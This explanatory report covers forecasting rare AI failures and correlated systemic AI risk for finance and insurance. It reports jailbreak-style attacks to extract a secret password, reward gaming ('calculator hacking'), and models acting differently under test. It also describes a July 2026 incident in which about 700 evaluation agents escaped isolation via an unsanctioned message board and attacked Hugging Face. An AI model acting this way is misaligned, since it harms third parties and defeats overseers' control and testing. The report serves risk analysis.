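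Schwarzer and Niekum trace the worst underestimates to kinds of request missing from the test set. In their example, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the requests are specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attacks, the line describes the ordinary requests accurately but misses the ones that cause the failures. Premise 1, that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, fails here for the same reason as in the earlier example of a market with a second, rarer source of losses.

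To fix this, they retrain the model until its tail is straight enough to forecast. In the password example, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained to lower a score may learn to do so without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies and found no such leaks.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

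Researchers had earlier tried to measure very small probabilities instead of extrapolating to them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model given random text would choose a particular word, or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. They used models small enough to run about 4 billion times each, which let them find the true probabilities. They allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs to find probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

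Importance sampling was the better approach. The tester makes dangerous inputs more common, then corrects for this when counting failures. Suppose one request in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A tester who puts the phrase into one test in ten makes it 100,000 times too common, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand tests then give about 100 failures and the correct failure rate of one in a million.

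A search works only if the tester can find a phrase that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton so also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extending it to rarer cases, which requires no example of a failure. This method did worse in their tests, but it might still work where a search is hopeless. Their hardest case is a model that looks for clues about whether it is being tested and misbehaves only in real use.

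Later work has extended both approaches:

- Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method for small models depends on the cost of an underestimate. A method that tends to guess too high can be the better choice if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.
- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to measure error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% on nearly solved benchmarks, with a standard error of about 1% of the rate.
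- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into easier steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the combined probability is one in 100. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for artificial prompts, and they say the figures do not estimate how often it happens in real use.

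Jones and colleagues had complained that measuring p by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the measurement 10 to 20 times more efficient by altering a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting the estimate for the change. They tested the method on behaviours including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). It requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

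They also found that p depends heavily on how a request is worded. For one request that the model Llama-3.1-8B should refuse, the estimate was 1 in 7 million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 1 in 700. A test set with only one version of each request can easily miss a wording that is much more likely to make the model fail.

Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour is still an open problem. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) tested methods for generating them and found none that was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour really occurs, even for simple text patterns.

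### When real use differs from the tests

The Gumbel-tail method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution (premise 2). New users, tools or tasks can make this assumption false. In the password example, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test requests only from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release by testing it on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as the forecast. Across three releases of GPT-5-series models, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of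 the rate after release.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, including its tools. If the two had matched, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked over those few months mattered less than these differences.

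Replaying conversations makes tests more representative but doesn't make rare events easier to detect. The team expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, or 30,000 in a billion. A developer could estimate the rates of rarer misbehaviours by fitting the Gumbel-tail line to replayed conversations.

Premise 2 also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Every measured p would then describe its behaviour under test, and more tests would make the forecast more precise without correcting it. Williams and colleagues found that models took replayed conversations for tests far less often than conventional tests, and at rates close to those for real use. Replaying conversations therefore helps with testing chat, but long tasks with many tools are harder to imitate.

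Attackers cause a different problem, because they respond to what they learn. Someone who finds a request that works can repeat and publish it, so a request that was one in a million last week may be one in a thousand today. Premise 4, that measuring and managing a risk doesn't change it, also fails if developers block the attacks they find and attackers look for others. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt.

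To handle changing conditions, they propose to keep forecasting after release, using actual requests. The highest p seen so far would show how close the model is to a failure, and the line would show how much longer it could run at low risk. This would track gradual changes in use and measure the model outside a test. But it has the same weakness as a bank's moving window of past prices, because on the first day of a new kind of attack the forecast still reflects older requests. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the updated forecast may come too late.

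Premise 5 requires the developer to name the behaviour in advance and score it properly. A score based on a reply's first word does not measure the rest of the reply, let alone a plan that an AI agent carries out over several days. Williams and colleagues therefore also search simulated replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They show that this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

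The method doesn't address premise 3, which concerns losses that happen together. It treats requests as separate draws and forecasts how many will go wrong, or the chance that at least one will. The forecast of four bad prompts in ten million is the same whether the resulting failures are spread over a year or all happen within an hour.

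## Correlated failures among widely deployed AI systems

If thousands of AI systems fail within the same hour, they can disrupt a whole market or public service, whereas four failures spread over a year are separate incidents. A regulator therefore needs to know how failures are related as well as how often each system fails.

AI systems can fail together in three ways. Many organisations may use the same model, so one fault affects all of them. A biased model, for example, could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this single-model systemic risk. Different models can also fail in similar ways, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data, which the paper calls multi-model systemic risk. Finally, AI systems can react to each other, as the funds with VaR limits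 did. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe scenarios of this kind, such as AI agents that trade electricity and make prices unstable by copying each other, but they don't measure how likely these scenarios are.

### The correlation floor

Suppose N AI systems each estimate the fair price of a share. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two systems' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is the N individual variances plus N(N − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

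variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term containing N shrinks towards zero as more systems join. The other term, ρσ², is the correlation floor, which stays the same however many systems there are.

| Average correlation | 10 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.1σ² | 0.001σ² |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 0.5005σ² |

Going from 10 systems to 1,000 cuts the variance of their average estimate by 99% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, the average of all 1,000 estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

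### Algorithmic monoculture

When every decision-maker uses the same algorithm, ρ is close to 1. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this situation, which they called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judgements would, even though each decision-maker has good reason to adopt it.

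Suppose a screening algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If five employers use it, those 10% are rejected by all five. If each employer instead uses its own independent method, which wrongly rejects 20%, only about one good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. Any single employer would still prefer the shared algorithm, because it wrongly rejects half as many good applicants.

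Raghavan now thinks algorithmic monoculture is less dangerous than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that it makes a person more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they find the other objections indecisive. Other researchers have argued that monoculture can help applicants on average, because employers hire a similar number of people and those with offers have more jobs to choose from. But this defence depends on the number of jobs staying about the same. If a shared fault makes every system delete files or approve fraudulent payments, no comparable benefit offsets the losses.

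### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Language models tend to make the same errors, so using several of them does not eliminate the risk of correlated failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

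In both sets, models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and designs.

They also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these shared rejections were errors.

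Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are, so people would probably agree on them more often than chance too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a human comparison. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The correlation-floor formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

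N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent models above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli's comparison figure for human annotators was 5.8, which is somewhat too favorable to people because they also set the standard for a correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

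Majority voting among AI models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result in programming, from a study by Nogueira and colleagues. Voting among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

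### How often every model fails

Even accurate correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong, and each pair has four wrong questions in common. All three fail together on 4% of questions if every pair shares the same four, but never if each pair shares a different four. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

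Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted joint failures directly. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen then fitted a Gaussian copula, the tool that banks had used for mortgage securities, to the correlations between each pair of models. It predicted a joint failure rate of 2.3%. A copula with tail dependence, which allows for joint extremes, predicted only 2.6%. Chen attributes the gap to a few problems that are too hard for every model, which pairwise correlations don't capture.

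Because there were only 17 joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a joint failure, and a few such errors would noticeably change the result. The pattern did recur in a set of 63 programming problems, where 18 models all failed the same five.

The format of the questions had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of them. A model that doesn't know the answer can guess correctly from a short list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

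### When diversity helps

Combining different models can still improve accuracy. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. When the models differed in quality, voting usually reduced accuracy because two weak models could outvote a strong one.

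Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two AI systems each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the probability that both err on the same case is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this probability to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

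Tests of 15 models estimated each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An organisation choosing a second model to check the first should therefore consider its accuracy before its manufacturer.

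These tests cover ordinary mistakes in quiz answers. They don't measure the benefit of having several providers when one has an outage or releases a faulty update, since customers of the others may be unaffected. Diversity protects less reliably against deliberate attacks. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, inputs designed to fool one model also fool others to the extent that the models share structure.

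### AI traders and a false story

Shared errors can do more damage when the systems' actions change the situation they are all responding to. Ross, So and colleagues studied this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), using language models that traded a single share.

The researchers first gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then removed the part of the model's trading that the price gap explained. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, for example, a model should buy because of the $20 gap. The remainder, or residual, is the model's response to everything else.

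Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, residuals were more strongly correlated when the paired models scored higher on general tests of ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ability and shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of the residuals only from 0.021 to 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, close to the example in the table above.

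The 21 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in six of them. In a comparable analysis, Chen found that ignoring this kind of overlap made a confidence interval about three times too narrow. A correction that large would make the link with capability statistically insignificant. Kim and colleagues' much larger study makes the link more believable, but they also found an effect of sharing a provider, which 21 pairs could easily miss. Similar residuals may also not be errors, since two good traders may respond the same way to the same analyst's report.

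The team then simulated a market over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. Similar behaviour helped in this market because the models had accurate information about the share's value.

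In the final experiment, every model read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed true value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower one. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the false commentary.

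The experimenters imposed this falsehood on every trader. Any group of traders that believed it would push a $120 share towards roughly $90, even if the mistakes they made on their own had nothing in common. The result therefore shows how much harm a shared falsehood can do, but it does not measure how often one would fool real trading systems that use different sources of news.

Each simulated market also contained only one language model, so the experiments don't test whether a mixture of models would be safer. They don't show that the rising correlation between more capable models causes the damage, although the paper's title suggests it does. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times in the ordinary market and three times with the commentary. The market had a single asset, and none of their models is among the strongest of late 2026.

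### A shared model as a common shock

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, approach the problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study a "fleet" of AI agents built on the same model.

In the simplest version, each agent has its own random losses, which average μ. With probability p, a fault in the shared model, such as a bad update, also costs every agent an amount M in the same period. As the fleet grows, the agents' individual luck averages out but the common shock remains. If p is no larger than the share of worst cases being averaged, 1 − τ, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

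μ + Mp/(1 − τ)

In their example, μ is 0.15, M is 1, p is 3%, and the expected shortfall covers the worst 5% of periods. Shocks account for three fifths of those periods, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75 per agent, compared with an average loss of 0.18. Making the fleet a thousand times larger doesn't reduce the expected shortfall per agent.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent through shared tools or passwords. Suppose each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. If cq is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share S of the fleet, where

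S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

| Average number of agents each one infects (cq) | Share of the fleet a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Close to zero |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 80% |

Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to a quarter of the share it would otherwise reach. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group gets around that limit. A compromised agent may also persuade others to act by sending them messages. If each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion, neither route looks dangerous alone, but the total of 1.2 is above 1, the threshold for sustained spread. Adding the two rates assumes that persuaded agents also spread the problem by both routes, and the exact threshold assumes that agents are linked at random.

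### Does only prevention work?

Nagaraj and Lee's central claim is that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the floor for irreversible harm. In their formula, the floor depends on the share of agents exposed to the common shock and the strength of prevention, meaning how far the developer has removed the agents' ability to do the harm. With their example figures, the floor is 0.30 when every agent is exposed and there is no prevention. Either halving the exposed share or applying half-strength prevention lowers it to 0.16, and complete prevention lowers it to 0.01.

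Monitoring doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that monitoring acts only after an irreversible action is complete. The claim follows from this assumption, which rules out a monitor that reduces the average loss by seeing the first few agents delete their databases and switching off the rest. The assumption is reasonable if a shock reaches all the agents within a second, but too pessimistic if the shock takes a day. A bank could also delay every large transfer by an hour, which would give a monitor time to stop the bad ones. Whether to call that monitoring or prevention is partly a matter of definition.

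Nagaraj and Lee count three measures as structural prevention. Under the theorem, a developer can either remove a dangerous ability or reduce the number of agents that depend on the same model. Limiting which agents can exchange messages also helps when agents can persuade each other. The paper's policy advice is to limit dependence on any single model in advance.

Using different models might not prevent correlated failures. In another version of the theory, agents share no model but copy each other more when conditions are bad, so their losses rise together. This is a form of endogenous risk. Early evidence is mildly reassuring. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. Nobody has yet tested whether the models copy each other more under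 stress.

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem. A whole history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none. By the 3/n rule, 100 periods without a common shock are compatible with any probability from zero to 3%. In their example, that range of probabilities gives an expected shortfall between 0.15 and 0.75. Regulators can use the theory to identify which quantities matter, but they can't yet use it to estimate how large those quantities are.

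### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The case shows that many agents can take part in the same harmful act even when their developer has tried to isolate them. A risk model that treated them as isolated would have left out the message board, so premise 5, that the model covers the ways a loss can arise, would have been false.

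The 1,200 agents were in the same evaluation and could influence each other, so they are closer to a single observation than to a large sample. If each had decided independently, the estimated probability of joining would be 58%, give or take three percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions, they would provide about as much information as two independent agents. The agents did not all behave identically, since about 500 didn't join. But the headcount alone isn't enough to determine how much similar tendencies and reading the same messages each contributed to the others' decisions to join.

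A single incident is also a poor guide to frequency. If developers had run 1,000 comparable evaluations and this was the only such incident, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 evaluations to 1 in 180. The 1,000 is hypothetical, and a real count would require deciding which evaluations are comparable. People also chose to study this case because it happened, which creates the same selection problem as estimating a heatwave's return period after it sets a record. Developers could learn more by reporting how many evaluations they run and counting smaller cases, such as two or three agents sharing answers, which are probably more common.

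## Estimating AI losses without a loss record

Insurers and financial supervisors have to make decisions about AI risk before there are enough incidents to estimate losses from. An insurer that renews a company's liability policy today covers liability for what the company's AI systems do over the next year, unless the policy excludes it. So far, insurers have mostly covered failures they can test for and excluded risks they can't price. Some researchers ask experts to estimate the missing numbers, and supervisors are discussing stress tests.

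### Why insurers fear accumulation

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than about $127 million only once in 200 years.

Now suppose half of each business's risk comes from a possible fault in an AI model they all use. The expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays about $50 million in most years and $10 billion once in 200 years. If it collects $150 million a year in premiums, it needs 100 years of profits to cover the $10 billion.

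Insurers call this accumulation. They can limit the loss from a single enormous claim by capping what each policy pays, but the $1 million cap in the example doesn't help when all 10,000 customers claim at once.

Hurricane insurers check addresses to avoid covering too many houses on one coast. But businesses in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model, and some may not know it because a supplier built the model into other software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers don't know how customers will use their models, and users may never hear about weaknesses the developers know of.

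*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says traditional actuarial methods help least with the part of an AI premium that covers accumulation. It considers this risk low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most AI systems still do narrow jobs, but it expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. A clean claims record can't confirm that the risk is low, because the insurer in the example has a 95% chance of going ten years without a shared fault.

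### Exclusions and new policies

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 published types of AI threat with 26 insurance products. It finds that insurers are sorting AI risks by cause. Some openly cover declines in a model's performance, while others cover false statements by chatbots, intellectual property disputes or the response to a deepfake. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial test. An insurer can set a premium for such a policy because it can measure the tool's performance first.

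Many older policies are silent on AI, meaning they neither include nor exclude it. Insurers learned from computer attacks that silent policies can expose them to large claims. After the NotPetya malware of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

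To avoid a repeat, some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which produces standard policy wordings as well as catastrophe models, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of professional and management cover.

When an insurer excludes a risk, someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that limits and exclusions together leave the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks. Exclusions also remove a source of information, because a risk that no one will insure has no published price.

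### The CrowdStrike outage

The nearest measured precedent for a shared AI fault involved ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

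Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. Canadian regulators use the event as a case study in dependence on shared suppliers. The figure matches an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that covered only the 500 largest US companies and left out Microsoft, so the worldwide loss was larger. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of its figure, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion. Even after the event, the top of that range was almost four times the bottom.

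Insurers had modelled similar failures before the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. In 2018, Lloyd's published a scenario in which one of the three largest cloud providers goes offline for three to six days. Lloyd's estimated US losses at $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay about a fifth. The CrowdStrike outage was smaller, and the insured share was similar or somewhat lower, so the scenario looks reasonable for an event of that kind.

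The outage was a much weaker test of the models' estimates of extreme losses, because a model can be right about an outage of CrowdStrike's size and badly wrong about one 20 times larger. In 2023 the insurance broker Guy Carpenter compared several commercial models of cyber catastrophes. Their estimates of the insured loss to expect once in 200 years ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. CyberCube's highest figure for the outage is less than a tenth of the lowest of those estimates.

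A faulty AI model could also cause a different kind of loss from the 2024 computer crashes. Those computers stopped working until someone repaired them, but an AI agent with a bad update might keep approving payments.

### From attack steps to an expected loss

Without a suitable precedent, researchers can break a possible loss into steps and ask experts about each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine types of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, they calculate

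expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year, and each attempt has an 8% chance of succeeding and causing $500,000 of damage, the expected damage is $80 million a year.

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step, because an attack in the model succeeds only if every step does. The team started from a standard list of 14 kinds of step and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. Experts then estimated how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had.

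This condition matters because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose half of them pass each of five steps 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. On average, attackers pass each step half the time, and multiplying those five probabilities gives a 3% chance of success. The true figure is about 30%, because the skilled half pass all five steps about 59% of the time.

The team first estimated damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using police and industry data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks in two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. One level of AI ability matched the best results of October 2025, and a "saturated" level meant solving even the hardest tasks. Because the estimates are tied to test scores, an analyst can update the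 forecast when a new model comes out, without waiting for losses.

For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 the team approached. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The scenario required about 50 such judgements from each expert.

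A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied them. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of expected annual damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline.

The spread of that distribution represents doubt about the average year, so an insurer can't use it to find the loss in a very bad year. Expected annual damage of $80 million could mean 160 separate attacks a year at $500,000 each or a 1-in-100 chance each year of an $8 billion attack on thousands of companies at once, and an insurer worried about accumulation needs to know which.

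### How errors multiply, and how far the experts differed

Small errors in the estimates for each step can produce a large error in the result. The table shows the chance that a whole attack succeeds if every step is equally likely to succeed.

| Steps | 70% per step | 80% per step | 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 12% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% | 35% |

Seemingly small differences in the probability assigned to each step compound. If one expert gives each of ten steps a 70% chance and another gives each 90%, their estimates of the chance that all ten happen differ by a factor of about 12.

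Errors in the four main factors multiply too. If an expert's estimate of each factor is typically off by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four. But if the expert is too high by a factor of two on all four, the result is too high by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues draw all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves an expert's tendency to err in the same direction instead of averaging it away.

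The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, probably because they ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

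The team also checked whether experts who differed most from the group reported wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation between difference from the group and range width averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. Agreement with the group is a poor measure of accuracy because all nine experts could be wrong.

The resulting distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above its upper quartile, the level that only a quarter of the results exceed. A single high estimate can have this effect. If eight experts expect $100 million of damage and a ninth expects $10 billion, the average is $1.2 billion, which is far from every expert's estimate. If the study's distribution were log-normal, its 95th percentile would be at least 85 times its 5th.

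To cover all nine scenarios cheaply, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but because all five were the same model, their errors are probably correlated, and adding more of them would soon stop reducing the overall error. Their narrower range of estimates could give a reader false confidence.

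### What supervisors have asked for

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests and accused them of a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of the year, which would bring those companies under financial supervision.

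Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the accusation in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios and adding them to tests of firms' cyber defences. It was also working with foreign counterparts to develop simulations of when AI trading agents would copy each other. Breeden reported no results from this work, and the government had not yet designated any supplier. The evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but Breeden expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

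In October the Bank had still not decided whether to make AI turmoil the subject of its next system-wide exercise, according to people quoted by Claims Journal. The current exercise on private markets already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development. That part of the exercise tests what happens if investors have overpaid for AI, and there are precedents for this, such as the dot-com crash of 2000. A test of what happens if AI systems fail or trade alike would be new.

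Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers, he warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in markets. According to the FSB (2026), he asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their critical suppliers could recover from disruption. These requests don't depend on a loss estimate, and the FSB's announcement doesn't include one.

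The European Central Bank's (ECB) analysis followed in November, in a special feature of its Financial Stability Review. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) focuses on banks and asset managers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that firms can share a risk through the same technology even when they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The feature calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers and changes to market safeguards.

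Supervisors also ask market contacts for their opinions. Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) reports that 50% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 30% six months earlier. The survey had about 20 respondents, so the increase was roughly four people.

None of these initiatives has yet produced a published estimate of losses from widespread AI failure. The Bank's scenario work could help most, because a stress test needs only an agreed scenario and a list of who depends on which supplier. The ECB's request for better data suggests that supervisors don't yet have that list.

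### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but it uses the term differently from how financial regulators use it. Hacker and colleagues identify three conditions in the Act's definition. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. It must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

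A code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. It lists four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include many customers failing at the same time, though developers must also look for risks beyond these four.

EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the EU's market and economy. Regulators have to study how firms depend on each other to apply this definition, but they start with what a single model can do when they apply the AI Act.

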